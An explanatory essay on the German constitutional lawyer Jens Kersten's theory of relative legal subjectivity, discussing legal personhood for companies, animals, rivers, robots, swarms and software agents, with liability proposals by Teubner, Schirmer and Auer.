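# Jens Kersten on the legal subjectivity of robots, animals and plants

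## Kersten's writings and the legal terms they use

A legal subject, or legal person, is anyone or anything that can hold legal rights or duties of its own. Human beings, companies, foundations and states are all legal subjects. Jens Kersten, a German constitutional lawyer, argues that lawmakers grant this status (*Rechtssubjektivität*, or legal subjectivity) for a purpose and to the extent that fits the holder, and that human beings do not have it by nature. He argues that lawmakers could also grant it to machines, animals, plants and ecosystems.

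Kersten has held the Chair of Public Law and Governance at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München (LMU) since 2008, according to LMU's interview *I would give nature rights* (2022). In 2012 and 2013 Kersten was also Carson Professor at the university's Rachel Carson Center for Environment and Society. Kersten's research covers bioethics, digital governance and the Anthropocene, the proposed geological age in which humanity has become a force of nature. Kersten's doctoral thesis, published as a book in 2000, dealt with Georg Jellinek, the lawyer who worked out around 1900 what it means for a citizen to hold a right against the state. In 2011 Kersten edited a new printing of Jellinek's main work on the subject.

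### Writings on machines and on nature

Kersten came to legal subjectivity from two directions, technology and the environment. The faculty's publication list, LMU's *Prof. Dr. jur. Jens Kersten*, shows the two alternating over about a decade:

- *Leviathan und Hive* (2012), an article on swarm intelligence and the legal order of the state.
- *Das Anthropozän-Konzept* (2014), a book that counts animals, plants and landscapes among the new actors in the legal system.
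- *Menschen und Maschinen* ("Humans and Machines", 2015), an essay in the law journal *JuristenZeitung* on instrumental, symbiotic and autonomous relations between the two.
- *Die maschinelle Person* ("The Machine Person", 2016), a book chapter on new rules for machines.
- *Relative Rechtssubjektivität* ("Relative Legal Subjectivity", 2017), the central article, on autonomous automata and emergent swarms.
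- *Who Needs Rights of Nature* (2017), a five-page essay in English for a Rachel Carson Center collection.
- *Natur als Rechtssubjekt* ("Nature as a Legal Subject", 2020), an essay in *Natur- und Artenschutz* (2020), an issue of a magazine from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education.
- *Die dritte Revolution* ("The Third Revolution", 2022), a plea for an ecological constitution in the monthly *Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik* (2022).
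- *Das ökologische Grundgesetz* ("The Ecological Basic Law", 2022), the same programme at book length. The Basic Law is Germany's constitution.
- *Ecological Constitutionalism* (2023), an English essay that addresses the demand to the states of the Global North in general.

The faculty's list stops in 2023, but a 2025 article in *politische ökologie* still draws on Kersten's work for the view that new holders of rights have been the logical answer to deep political and social crises.

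The 2017 article appeared in a special issue of the *Zeitschrift für Rechtssoziologie*, the German journal of law and society, titled "Neue Theorien des Rechtssubjekts" (new theories of the legal subject). Kersten's article directly follows the introduction by Sophie Arndt and Malte-C. Gruber. In later articles, Anna Henkel considers how law helps to make material things autonomous, Roman Guski discusses the paradoxes of subjective rights, and Vagias Karavas proposes a "parliament of body fragments", a legal constitution for the human body in biomedicine. The issue deals with legal theory and sociology, unlike the commentaries in which German lawyers look up current law. In his title, Kersten uses "relative" to describe a status that depends on context and purpose and that lawmakers can grant in part.

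The two essays in English, the 2020 magazine essay, the *Blätter* essay and a 2018 book review, *Unterwachen und Schlafen*, are free to read. In the review, Kersten asks whether machines should face people as objects or as juristic persons. The 2015 and 2017 articles appeared in subscription journals, and C. H. Beck sells the 2022 book. Anyone writing about the 2017 article without access to the journal therefore has to rely on Kersten's free texts and on other works that describe it.

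### Persons and things

Kersten's question in the review, object or juristic person, assumes a division that Western lawyers rely on everywhere. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, calls it the orthodox inventory of the universe, in which everything is either a person or a thing. Persons hold rights or duties, or at least can hold them. Everything else is a thing, which persons can own, sell or throw away.

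The law classes machines as things. Wendehorst (2020) explains in *Ist der Roboter haftbar?* ("Is the Robot Liable?") that many legal rules concern machines, but none has a machine as its addressee. The rules bind the people who make or operate machines. If a robot lawnmower injures a child, for example, the parents would sue the manufacturer or the owner.

Lawyers distinguish natural persons, meaning human beings from birth, from juristic (or artificial) persons such as companies. Kurki also distinguishes active from passive legal persons, which matters in later disputes. An adult of sound mind is an active legal person, who makes decisions about their own affairs and is responsible for them. An infant is a passive legal person, who can own a house but needs someone else to administer it, and is not held responsible for anything.

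That example bears on how demanding a definition of legal personhood should be. Some lawyers require a legal person to have both rights and duties, while others accept either. Under the stricter definition, infants would not be legal persons because they cannot bear legal responsibilities. Kurki finds this result unpalatable, and it is a strong reason to prefer the looser definition. If infants are legal persons, an inability to act or to bear blame cannot by itself disqualify other candidates. Meeting the looser definition does not mean that a candidate should receive the status. Kurki treats what legal personhood means, who has it, who could have it and who should have it as separate questions.

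### Rights and the capacity to hold them

The German word *Recht* means both "law" and "right", and German lawyers use adjectives to distinguish the two. Objective law is the body of rules, while a subjective right belongs to a particular holder, who can enforce it. For example, a tenant whose heating fails has a subjective right to the repair and can take the landlord to court. The constitution can also oblige the state to do something without giving anyone a right to enforce that duty, as Article 20a does for the protection of the environment and animals.

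Jellinek sorted the relations between citizen and state into four: the citizen's duties, freedom from the state, claims to benefits from it, and participation in it. Kersten takes from Jellinek the idea that a subjective right gives people the ability to set the legal order in motion. In the essay in *Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik*, Kersten explains that when someone invokes a right, in their own interest or another's, a conflict follows, and either a court decides it or the legislature steps in with a new rule. This keeps the law up to date. The process can't start if nobody holds a subjective right, and much of Kersten's case for new legal subjects depends on this practical observation about litigation.

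Philosophers of law disagree about what it takes to hold a right. Kurki illustrates the two main theories with a debt that Maria owes to Ali. According to the will theory, Ali has a right because he can choose to demand the money or to waive it. According to the interest theory, he has a right because Maria's duty serves his interests. Both theories imply that Ali has a right, but they differ on entities that cannot demand or waive anything. German lawyers define a subjective right by its enforceability, and they let a guardian enforce it for the holder. The holder therefore need not be the one who chooses, although the definition may sound like the will theory.

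Legal capacity (*Rechtsfähigkeit*) is the ability to hold any rights or duties at all. A newborn who owns nothing can inherit a farm because they already have this capacity. Kurki notes that enslaved people in the United States before the Civil War lacked it and so could not conclude an enforceable contract. The English term can mislead, because writers on disability law also use "legal capacity" for the power to make one's own decisions. *Rechtsfähigkeit* does not depend on that power, and under German law a baby has it to the same extent as an adult.

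Capacity can also be partial (*Teilrechtsfähigkeit*), meaning the holder can have some rights or duties but not others. Lawyers often cite the unborn child as an example. Under the German Civil Code, full legal capacity begins with birth, but a child conceived before a parent's death can inherit from that parent if it is born alive. The Code also lets a child claim compensation for lost maintenance if someone fatally injured a parent after the child was conceived but before it was born. Partial capacity also appeals to those who want an "electronic person", a legal status for autonomous machines or software, because they can ask for only a few specific rights and duties.

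### A company and a foundation

Juristic persons are the most familiar example of legal subjects that are not human. Suppose three friends set up a limited company (in German a GmbH) to run a bakery. The company owns the ovens, rents the shop and owes the bakers their wages. A managing director signs for it. If all three friends sell their shares, the lease and the employment contracts continue because the company is the party to them. If the bakery fails, its creditors can normally claim only the company's assets, not the friends' savings.

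A foundation goes a step further, since it has no shareholders, members or owners. The holder of the rights is, in effect, a purpose with property attached. For example, a founder sets aside a fortune for scholarships, a public authority recognises the foundation, and a board spends the income on students long after the founder's death.

Wendehorst cautions that human beings made the legal order for human beings, and that humans ultimately act for a juristic person such as a GmbH. This is right about action, since a foundation without a board could do nothing. It is less decisive about whose interests count. Board members have to pursue the foundation's purpose even where they would rather spend the money on something else, so the people who act for a legal subject can be quite separate from the interest they serve. A critic may correctly reply that the purpose still came from a human founder.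 This leaves a difference between a foundation and, for example, a river, which nobody founded for any purpose.

The company also shows why lawyers distinguish legal persons from moral persons. In ethics, a moral person is usually a moral agent, someone who can weigh moral reasons and act on them. Kurki reports that some philosophers use the phrase more widely, for any being that matters morally in its own right. Few people would say that the shareholders wrong the bakery company by dissolving it, though it is a legal person. A dog in pain matters morally on most views, but it is not a legal person in German law. The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen drew a sharper line, holding that "human being" is a concept of biology, while a person in law is just a set of rights and duties that lawyers attribute to someone.

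Inferences in both directions therefore need an argument. Showing that an animal can suffer gives a reason to protect it, but further steps are needed to conclude that legal personhood is the right form of protection. Conversely, a legislature that made a delivery robot a legal subject to settle who pays for accidents would not be declaring that the robot has feelings or dignity.

### How Article 19(3) works

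German constitutional law already has a rule for allocating rights among different kinds of legal subjects. The Basic Law opens with a catalogue of basic rights, which bind the state and can be defended by their holders before the Federal Constitutional Court. Article 19(3) extends these rights to domestic juristic persons "to the extent that the nature of such rights permits", in the translation used by LMU's *On the fundamental rights of foxes* (2023).

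Ordinarily, a lawyer applies the clause one right at a time. The bakery company has the basic right to property, so if the state takes its ovens, the company can complain in its own name and the shareholders need not appear. The scholarship foundation can defend its endowment in the same way. The article from LMU lists commercial freedom among the rights companies have and freedom of movement among those they lack. Neither the company nor the foundation has a right to life, because that right protects a living body. If a police officer unlawfully shoots the managing director, the state has violated the director's own right to life.

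Article 19(3) of the Basic Law does not list the rights that juristic persons have. According to *Grundrechtsberechtigung juristischer Personen (Art. 19 Abs. 3 GG)*, an article in the law-training journal *JURA*, a proposal to name these rights was made during drafting, but the final text leaves the selection open. It also does not define what qualifies as a juristic person. Grammatically, the phrase *ihrem Wesen nach* ("by their nature") refers to the nature of the rights. In harder cases, though, the *JURA* article finds that whether a right applies also depends on whether one sees juristic persons mainly as a device through which humans exercise their own freedom or as something with a standing of its own. On the first view, the clause is a poor model for rights holders with no humans behind them.

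Kurki describes the American doctrine that corporations have some constitutional rights as idiosyncratic. A clause in the German constitution expressly gives corporations such rights, and hardly anyone in Germany finds this odd. Kersten relies on that familiarity in the 2022 interview with LMU, proposing that the clause also cover "ecological persons", such as animals and ecosystems. Kersten would leave the details to the legislature, which has already worked out the rights of limited companies and stock corporations in commercial law.

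## Why Kersten treats legal subjectivity as relative

Giving basic rights to foxes and forests through Article 19(3) makes sense only if lawmakers are free to decide who counts as a legal subject. Kersten argues for that freedom in his short English essay *Who Needs Rights of Nature* (2017) and adds to the argument in later interviews.

### The argument

Kersten starts from the view that law is constructive, meaning that lawmakers can choose between concepts to solve a social, economic or ecological problem. If factories are poisoning a river, lawmakers can treat the river as a good and put a price on the damage, or they can make it a legal person and appoint an environmental organisation to sue in its name. On this view, neither concept describes the river more truly, and lawmakers should pick the one that deals better with the pollution.

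Kersten thinks the legal concept of a person comes with no philosophical theory attached, which leaves legal systems free to choose what counts as a legal subject. People who take their idea of a person from Aristotle or Kant will be reluctant to call an animal, a plant or a stone a legal subject. But Kersten points out that they should be just as reluctant about firms and trusts, and lawyers rarely are. Lawyers "travel with very light luggage" and use the concept when it is "appropriate, practical, or fair" in solving a conflict.

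Firms and trusts have been legal persons for centuries, medieval courts tried animals and trees, and lawyers now discuss legal personhood for robots and software. Kersten therefore attributes the continued exclusion of animals and plants to tradition, power and economic interest rather than to philosophical reasons. Lawyers accept an accumulation of money as a legal person, but not a living animal. Enforceable rights would make it much harder to kill or destroy animals and plants, so people who profit from doing so have a reason to object. In *A Matter of Habit*, an interview with Kersten and Wesche, Kersten describes the resistance as habit and denies that there is any rational obstacle.

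Finally, lawmakers can grant legal subjectivity in part. Kersten told LMU in 2023 that foxes could have basic rights to life, freedom of movement and physical integrity, while a forest could have a right to its own integrity. Neither would have all the rights humans have. Duties could vary too. A river would have to comply with water law, and animals that made a profit from their own nature park could owe tax on the profit.

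Kersten concludes that nothing is excluded in principle from legal subjectivity, and that lawmakers should ask in each case whether recognition would be appropriate, practical or fair. The essay ends with the French sociologist Bruno Latour's remark that lawyers have "always been polite enough to admit their relativism and constructivism".

### Relative, graded and relational

Relative, graded and relational legal subjectivity are easy to confuse. Legal subjectivity is *relative* if it depends on the legal system and on the purpose for which lawmakers grant it. It is *graded* if it can be partial, like the legal capacity of an unborn child, and *relational* if it arises from the holder's relations with others.

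Kersten's texts clearly support the relative view, which has a long history in German legal thought. Augsberg's *Der Anthropozentrismus des juristischen Personenbegriffs* ("The Anthropocentrism of the Legal Concept of the Person", 2016) quotes the legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch, who wrote in 1932 that nobody is a person by nature or by birth, as slavery shows. In *Legal Personhood for Nonhuman and Future Entities* (2025), the Graz legal philosopher Christian Hiebaum adds that an entity can be a person in one legal system and not in another. Even within one system, the law can treat it as a person in one context and an object in another.

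Gruber's *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects in Electronic Commerce* (2014) also supports the graded view. It describes legal subjectivity as having developed through intermediate stages and produced many types of partial legal subject.

A status can be relative without being graded. For example, a parliament might decide on policy grounds who gets the full set of rights and give everyone else nothing. Rights would be graded but not relative if, as a philosopher might hold, they naturally increased with the capacity to suffer. Kersten needs both ideas, because few people would accept a river as a legal subject if it then had to receive every human right.

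Once legal status is a matter of degree, we learn very little from calling a fox a legal person until someone lists its rights. Kurki makes this point with a "bundle theory", which breaks legal personhood into components such as protection of life and liberty, the ability to own property, immunity from being owned, standing in court, the power to make contracts and legal responsibility. An infant has only the passive components, while an adult normally has them all. For Kurki, anything with a right or duty is a legal subject, but a legal person needs a large share of the bundle. A fox with a single right would therefore be a legal subject but not yet a legal person.

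Some lawyers doubt that a partial status would stay partial. A contributor to Oxford Law Blogs (2019) warns of a "humanization trap" in which, once autonomous systems are legal persons, the law will presume they have legal capacity in specific matters too. Companies offer mixed evidence. After centuries as legal persons they still can't vote, but American courts have given them some constitutional rights.

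A relational theory can be found elsewhere, in Folková's *Negotiating Personhood Beyond the Human* (2025), which draws on Latour's philosophy and on the anthropologist Guido Sprenger's work on animist societies. Latour holds that things become real through their relations, and that humans and non-humans form groups whose membership is always under negotiation. In the societies Sprenger describes, people may regard the same entity as a person in one situation and as a thing in another, depending on whether they take what it does as communication, which is often unpredictable, or as a fairly predictable effect. For example, villagers who read a flood as a message might regard the river as a person, while a hydrologist who had forecast the flood would regard the river as a thing.

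In Kersten's account, the legislature grants an entity rights for a reason, and everyone has to respect those rights, including people who have never dealt with the holder. This approach is less sensitive to circumstances than the relational theory, but it suits courts better. A creditor needs to know whether a company exists, and the answer can't depend on how the creditor experiences the company. Folková presents the relational theory as a thought experiment rather than a ready-made legal framework.

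Kersten comes closest to relational language in a comment to LMU, where he says the aim for people and nature is "to create a relationship between the two on equal terms". He is describing what recognition should achieve and doesn't explain where the status comes from. Augsberg uses "relational" in a second sense that fits Kersten better. In this view, a legal person is simply a point to which lawyers attribute rights and duties, so legal relations make up the person. This applies to humans as much as to companies, and it requires no encounter or communication.

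### Companies and foundations as precedents

A common objection to the company analogy is that every company has humans behind it. In the interview with Kersten and Wesche, Kersten replies that in large corporations and banks this human factor is often very abstract. He adds that lawyers recognise foundations, which have no single person behind them.

The point about large corporations is weak, because a hundred thousand scattered shareholders are still people with money at stake. Foundations are a better example, but the human founder matters as soon as someone has to act for the foundation. The board of a scholarship foundation can look up what the founder wanted. A river's guardian has no founder to consult when deciding, for example, whether to remove an old weir, which would help migrating fish but drain a wetland upstream. Parliament could write a purpose into the statute, but the guardian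 would then be defending parliament's idea of a healthy river, much as a foundation's board carries out its founder's wishes. That might work well in practice, but it falls short of Kersten's promise that nature could safeguard its own interests.

Hiebaum answers a related objection, that companies and states are human creations while animals and ecosystems are not. His counterexample is a national park, which consists of trees, rivers and mountains but is a national park because people designated it as one. That designation changes how others must treat it. Hiebaum sees no reason why people could not designate something as a legal person in the same way, provided it is clear what they are designating. Augsberg argues that even if juristic persons only ever serve human ends, they prove that lawyers can extend legal personhood beyond human beings. Both replies show that recognition is possible.

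Kurki draws a distinction that shows another weakness in the analogy. When Jane Smith sets up Jane Smith, Inc., the law lets her create a second legal identity, which she can later sell. Kurki calls such an identity a "legal platform", a bundle of rights and duties that can change hands. A fox, by contrast, already exists before any statute, and recognition would change how the law treats it. We can therefore infer less about foxes from how easily lawyers create companies than Kersten suggests.

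### Animals on trial

Kersten takes the medieval cases to show that animals and trees were legal persons. Augsberg's history of the animal trials only partly supports this. From the Middle Ages into the early modern period, courts occasionally held formal criminal trials of animals, mostly in northern France, then among the most legally advanced regions of Europe. Trained jurists conducted the trials, and the courts appointed lawyers for the animals and heard witnesses. Higher courts sometimes reversed convictions. Augsberg connects the trials with a growing trust in formal procedure from the thirteenth century onwards and rejects the popular explanation that they were a relic of superstition. The record is uneven, though, and one scholar he cites is sceptical about the reported trials of pests such as rats.

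Augsberg also warns against concluding that animals had previously counted as legal subjects. In the Roman tradition, they were things. The trials brought them into the law through procedure and punishment, but Augsberg's account does not suggest that an animal could have sued its owner.

Kurki's analysis of Finnish criminal law helps to explain how this is possible, because it separates the capacity to be a defendant from having interests that the criminal law protects. Slaves, for example, could be criminally liable although the law treated them as non-persons for most other purposes. A defender of Kersten could reply that a pig with a lawyer and an appeal had at least some procedural rights, which may be enough to make it a legal subject on the loosest definition. Still, the trials are much better evidence that medieval lawyers could apply court procedure to an animal than that they thought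 it had rights of its own.

### Whether anything can be a legal person

Hiebaum agrees with Kersten that almost anything can be a legal person. States, organisations and even the estates of dead people already are, so being non-human cannot rule something out. Hiebaum is unsure only whether the law could recognise a mere event, but suspects that it could.

Kurki calls this the "Anything-Goes View" and rejects it. It is hard to see what it would mean for a parliament to make a legal person of the sip of coffee that Kurki took at 5.35 p.m. on 26 June 2022. Kurki concludes that a legal person must have interests, so that things can be good or bad for it. Only active legal persons must also be capable of rational action. On this view, legal persons are mainly sentient beings and groups that can act together, and possibly AI systems. A parliament can validly pass a law that calls a river a legal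 person, but legal scholars may still conclude that the law does something else.

The coffee example doesn't settle much, because a sip is an event, and events are the one kind of candidate that Hiebaum also hesitates about. A river or a computer program lasts, and a statute can identify it. If the statute gives a river a guardian, a fund and the right to sue, judges will have to apply it whichever theory is correct. To that extent, Kurki and Hiebaum disagree about how to describe the arrangement, not about whether it can work.

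The disagreement matters more when Kersten says that recognition would be fair, because it is hard to be unfair to something for which nothing can go well or badly. Kersten assumes that landscapes and even the climate have interests. Tilo Wesche, the philosopher interviewed with Kersten, also supports rights for nature but denies this. He says that nature has needs, interests and goals only in a figurative sense, and that it can be a legal person but not a moral one. Kersten can therefore ignore Kurki's condition when arguing that recognition is practical, but needs something like it when arguing that recognition is fair to the river itself.

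Folková objects that Kurki's limits are human-centred, because they start from qualities that people value in themselves, such as rationality and the ability to feel pain, and extend them to other vertebrates. The criteria may well have arisen this way, but that doesn't make them wrong, since pain is bad for a dog regardless of who proposed it as a criterion.

### Interests and reasons

Kersten claims that the real arguments against rights of nature come from people with an economic interest in using nature, not from philosophy. This suspicion has historical grounds. Under the English doctrine of coverture, for example, a married woman's legal status largely merged into her husband's, which benefited husbands. But an opponent's motives do not show that the opponent is wrong. A mining company may have selfish reasons for calling a statute unworkable and still be right. Supporters have interests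 too, including the environmental organisations that would gain power by acting for nature in court.

Hiebaum also mentions objections unrelated to profit, such as conflicts with basic liberties and changes that could spread through many areas of law while barely helping the animals or ecosystems concerned. Sometimes an ordinary duty protects just as well. A ban on felling trees without a permit, for example, protects a tree without giving it a right. Hiebaum therefore warns against confusing what the law could be with what it should be. He also argues that moral status is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal personhood. That supports Kersten's claim that lawyers can manage without a philosophical theory of the person, but it leaves them with a policy question that they cannot settle by precedent.

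Kersten gives a separate argument for recognizing nature as a legal subject. Economic capital already defends its interests in court as a legal subject, often at the expense of the environment, so he thinks it is only fair to give "environmental capital" the same means. He compares this to equality of arms, the principle that both sides in a trial should have a comparable chance to make their case. This argument would hold even if medieval courts had never tried animals.

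Kersten's general test is less helpful, because "appropriate, practical, or fair" combines standards that can conflict, and he doesn't rank them. Companies pass because recognising them is practical, though few people think a company deserves its status. Giving rights to every wild animal might be fair but impractical. Kurki separates reasons to recognise something for its own sake from reasons based on the useful effects of doing so, and anyone applying Kersten's test would have to say which kind they are relying on.

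### Human dignity

Kersten told LMU that one right, the inviolability of dignity in Article 1 of the Basic Law, should remain reserved for humans, for historical reasons that go back to the Holocaust and the Second World War. He also argues that recognising companies as legal subjects has never harmed human dignity, and that recognising animals or ecosystems would not either.

On one reading, reserving dignity for humans fits Kersten's theory well. If lawmakers can grant legal subjectivity in part, they can grant it without dignity. His reason for the reservation is also historical, and does not rest on a claim that humans have a special nature from which the right to dignity follows.

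The theory also covers humans, which raises a problem. If legal subjectivity is something lawmakers grant for a purpose, a later parliament with other purposes might take it away, as slave-owning societies did. German constitutional law prevents this. Article 1 of the Basic Law protects every human being, and Article 79(3) forbids parliament to amend that principle. Augsberg argues that the Basic Law makes all humans legal persons but does not stop lawmakers from recognising non-humans as legal persons too.

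History alone probably cannot justify this one-way rule. The drafters of the Basic Law responded to the Nazi crimes as they did because they believed that the victims had a claim to respect which no statute could cancel. Kant held a similar view, and his influence on the law of persons is older than the Basic Law. Kurki traces the strict division between persons and things partly to Kant and Hegel, and says that the nineteenth-century jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny gave it its most prominent legal form. Savigny held that all law exists for the sake of the moral freedom in each human being. Lawyers registering a company may never think about any of this, but the concept of a legal person they use rests on more philosophy than Kersten says. Kersten could answer that courts need only the text of Article 1, whatever its drafters believed. That protects people in Germany, but it offers little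 to people in a country whose constitution has no such article.

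## Robots, software agents and swarms as legal subjects

Kersten does not think that the constitutional protection of human dignity rules out machines as legal subjects. Rossipaul (2023), in *Künstliche Intelligenz in Kommunikation und Kunst* ("Artificial Intelligence in Communication and Art"), cites Kersten's 2015 essay and 2017 article for this view and counts both among the texts that support legal subjectivity for AI. Kersten supervised the thesis behind the book, so Rossipaul knows his position well but is not a neutral judge of it. Both decide on legal status by the purpose it would serve, not by whether the machine has a soul, a consciousness or a will.

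### Tools, partners and autonomous machines

The title of the 2017 article pairs "autonomous automata" with "emergent swarms". Forster and Rieder (2021), in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte* ("Robots as Legal Subjects"), describe machines as autonomous if they can learn, and so change their own rules of behaviour, and carry out decisions without outside control. A delivery robot that learns to avoid a crowded street comes closer to this description than a vending machine, which is an automaton but not autonomous.

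Rossipaul classifies art made with AI as instrumental, symbiotic or autonomous, using the three relations from Kersten's 2015 essay. The painter Harold Cohen used his drawing program AARON as an instrument. Taryn Southern's *I Am AI* is symbiotic because the singer worked with software as a partner. Rossipaul classes Ai-Da, a humanoid robot that produces paintings and sculptures, as autonomous.

In the instrumental case, the law needs no new legal subject because it can treat the work as Cohen's. In the symbiotic case, Rossipaul considers whether the human and the machine should have separate rights or share one. The machine becomes a candidate for a legal subject by itself only in the autonomous case, and even there people can disagree about the facts, since someone had to build Ai-Da and arrange its exhibitions. The same program can be a tool in one studio and a partner in another, which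 fits Kersten's view that legal status depends on context.

Kersten's 2018 review discusses machines that people no longer operate through a visible screen or switch. One example is a floor in an older person's flat that tracks the resident's movements and responds when something goes wrong. The whole floor is the interface, but the resident doesn't notice it. Kersten suggests offering several versions of such systems so that residents can consciously choose between them. If nobody gives the machine commands, it is harder to describe it as merely carrying out someone's will, which raises Kersten's question of whether it is an object or a juristic person.

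In the review, Kersten also cautions that designers give machines human or animal features so that people will trust them, and that users may end up deceiving themselves. A friendly voice is therefore poor evidence that a machine should have rights. Kersten agrees with one contributor that Kant's idea of autonomy offers ethical and legal guidance that Latour's theory lacks. This is a stronger philosophical commitment than Kersten allows lawyers to make in his essay on the rights of nature.

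Kersten had earlier posed this as a question, but in 2023 he told LMU that autonomous forms of AI would make it necessary to recognise new electronic or digital persons. "Necessary" is stronger than his general theory supports. If lawmakers are free to choose between legal concepts, they can also keep treating machines as objects and change the liability rules instead.

### Why a swarm is harder to recognise

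In his 2012 article, Kersten defined a swarm as a group of individuals who act together without central control or hierarchy and whose combined effect goes beyond the sum of what each does. Lawyers and sociologists call such an effect "emergent".

Kersten's main example is the flash mob. In 2007 the trade union ver.di, in a dispute with employers, invited anyone who wanted to support it to join a flash mob in a shop, where participants filled trolleys with goods. Such messages spread from phone to phone, so chance decided whether 50 or 500 people came. If they caused damage, the union could blame strangers, and the shop would have to prove who had done what. Kersten thinks the labour courts should have banned the action for this reason. The participants can pursue a common goal while strategically avoiding forming a collective subject that anyone could hold responsible.

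These are human swarms, and Kersten warns against treating them like animal or computer swarms. Programmers can simulate a flock with three rules: each member keeps its distance, matches its neighbours' direction and stays near the group. Kersten finds these rules too schematic for people using social media. We should be equally careful about treating computer swarms like human ones, since pricing programs do not hide in a crowd to escape punishment.

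Attributing the result is still difficult, however. Suppose that 200 flour mills use pricing software, and that the programs react to each other until the price of flour doubles. No owner chose that price, and no program was designed to reach it. An authority could register a single delivery robot, require insurance for it and tell an injured pedestrian where to send a claim. For the pricing swarm, someone would first have to decide which programs belonged to it and at what moment, since some of them might leave by the next day.

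Kersten's account of collective organisms helps to explain why a company is easier to treat as a legal subject than a swarm. The nineteenth-century jurist Otto von Gierke held that associations are real organisms with a life beyond that of their members. Kersten instead describes networks that produce an emergent effect without forming a unit. A company has a name, a register entry and assets that remain when its shareholders change, while a swarm has these only if lawmakers supply them.

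The law can often deal with a swarm or network without making it a legal subject. The German Civil Code has four sections on swarms of bees, which settle who owns a swarm that has flown away, whether its owner may pursue it, and what happens if two swarms merge. Kersten's most familiar example of an emergent network is the market. The Basic Law protects competition through the freedoms of individual competitors, and European law protects it as an institution, but neither needs to make the market a legal person. These examples suggest that rules for the participants in a swarm of machines will usually work better than rights for the swarm itself.

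### When a purchasing agent makes a mistake

A software agent is a program that carries out tasks for someone and makes some of the decisions itself. The following example does not come from Kersten.

A bakery company pays a purchasing service to buy its flour, and the service leaves the ordering to a software agent. The agent weighs price, quality and expected demand. After a busy street festival, it treats one good week as a lasting trend and orders 40 tonnes instead of four. A careful human buyer would have noticed the mistake. The mill delivers the order, and €20,000 worth of flour spoils. The programmer had followed every standard, the service had tested and monitored the agent, and the bakery had given clear instructions.

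Such agents already exist. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, while people did the physical work. Claude sold some goods at a loss.

Teubner (2019) writes in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* ("Digital Legal Subjects?") that the prevailing view among German private lawyers is that software cannot act in the legal sense. A court would therefore ask only whether the purchasing service itself had broken a duty. If the service could prove that it had not, the bakery would bear the loss. But if a human employee had carelessly placed the same order, the service would have to pay under section 278 of the Civil Code, even if its managers had been careful.

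If the agent could conclude contracts in the bakery's name, as a human representative can, this would explain why the bakery has to pay the mill. Most lawyers already reach the same result by treating the agent's order as the bakery's own declaration, which Teubner calls an untenable fiction. The new power would allow a more honest explanation, but the bakery still would not get its €20,000 back.

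A liability fund could do that. If the service had paid €15,000 into a fund belonging to the agent, the bakery could claim that money. It could recover the remaining €5,000 only if the service were liable for it. If the law limited the claim to the fund, as it limits claims against a company to the company's assets, the bakery would lose that amount and the service's other money would be safe. A legal status for the agent could therefore protect the business that uses it.

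The bakery might also want to sue the agent directly, for example if it could not identify the firm operating it. The agent would need an entry in a register and someone to receive and answer the claim. If the agent had no fund or insurance, the bakery could win and still receive nothing.

None of these powers would give the agent a right to life, dignity, a vote or wages. The service could still sell it, copy it or switch it off. A sensible law would require only that the fund stay in place until the agent's creditors were paid.

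### Teubner and Schirmer on partial status

Teubner proposes a simpler solution for the bakery, in which lawmakers or courts give software agents just enough legal subjectivity to represent someone and to count as assistants in performing a contract. The purchasing service would then answer for the agent's mistake as it would for an employee's, and would owe the full €20,000. The agent would need no money of its own. The main effect of Teubner's "digital legal subject" would be that businesses pay for such mistakes more often.

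For Teubner, an agent qualifies if it chooses between alternatives by balancing several criteria, and if its programmer can correct its behaviour but cannot predict it or explain it afterwards. The agent does not need intelligence, feelings or self-awareness. Many current AI agents probably meet this low threshold.

Many lawyers would prefer strict liability, which makes the keeper of a dangerous thing pay for harm even if the keeper was not at fault. Teubner objects that such rules deal with machines that malfunction. The flour agent worked as its makers intended but made a bad decision. Strict liability also commonly excludes purely financial losses, so it might not help the bakery.

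Teubner calls the danger of such independent decisions the autonomy risk and adds two others. The association risk arises when people and software work so closely together that nobody can separate their contributions. Teubner suggests treating the human-machine team as a single point of attribution, though he admits that no one has tried it. The networking risk arises when many programs interact, as the pricing programs did. He thinks personification doesn't work here, because there is no identifiable actor to personify. Instead, the state would define a risk pool, and everyone whose decisions entered it would be a compulsory member and share liability.

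In *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Anna Beckers and Teubner assign a form of liability to each of the three risks. A business is liable for an autonomous assistant as it would be for a human one. Enterprise liability covers human-machine teams, and collective funds pay for damage from interconnected systems.

Kersten's categories roughly match these risks. His autonomous relations correspond to the autonomy risk, his symbiotic ones to the association risk and his swarms to the networking risk. But Teubner's theory is more relative than Kersten's, because the status depends on which risk has materialised in the particular case. The same program could be an assistant in one case and part of a risk pool in another. Teubner's theory is also clearer on swarms, because the pool pays without anyone having to pretend that the swarm acted.

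Schirmer, in *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, reaches a similar result by a different argument. He warns that full legal personhood would create a "humanization trap", in which lawmakers would have to explain why a robot should not enjoy worker protection. Under partial legal capacity, by contrast, the system starts with no rights and lawmakers have to justify each one they add. German law already treats a company in formation this way. It can hire staff and buy supplies, but it cannot yet do things that require registration.

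Schirmer compares present autonomous systems to servants, who decide some things for themselves but work for a master. He recommends giving them the legal capacity this role needs and waiting to see how the technology develops. This is more cautious than Kersten's prediction of electronic persons, and easier to correct. But it will avoid the trap only if courts keep starting from the assumption that these systems have no legal capacity.

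### Whether machines need a new status

Auer (2019), in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* ("Software Agents with Legal Capacity"), argues that Teubner's proposal is neither necessary nor suited to the risks he describes. Product liability already applies to manufacturers whatever their legal form, and nobody becomes a legal person merely because liability rules apply to them. Courts could likewise set stricter standards of care for those who program and use software, and shift the burden of proof.

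Auer also questions whether there is a gap to fill. Contract law normally makes people pay only for breaches they are responsible for, and many accidental losses stay with whoever suffers them. On this view, the bakery may have to bear the loss of the spoiled flour. Teubner would reply that the service should not escape liability by replacing an employee with a program.

Auer rejects this comparison because liability rules work through incentives. An employee who fears having to reimburse the employer will be more careful, but a program has no such fear. If engineers can make it respond to the threat of liability, they could more easily program it to avoid the mistake. This is a convincing argument against fining software or letting it pay damages from a fund in order to change its behavior. The argument is weaker against Teubner, because in his model the purchasing service pays, and it can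 choose better software or limit the size of orders.

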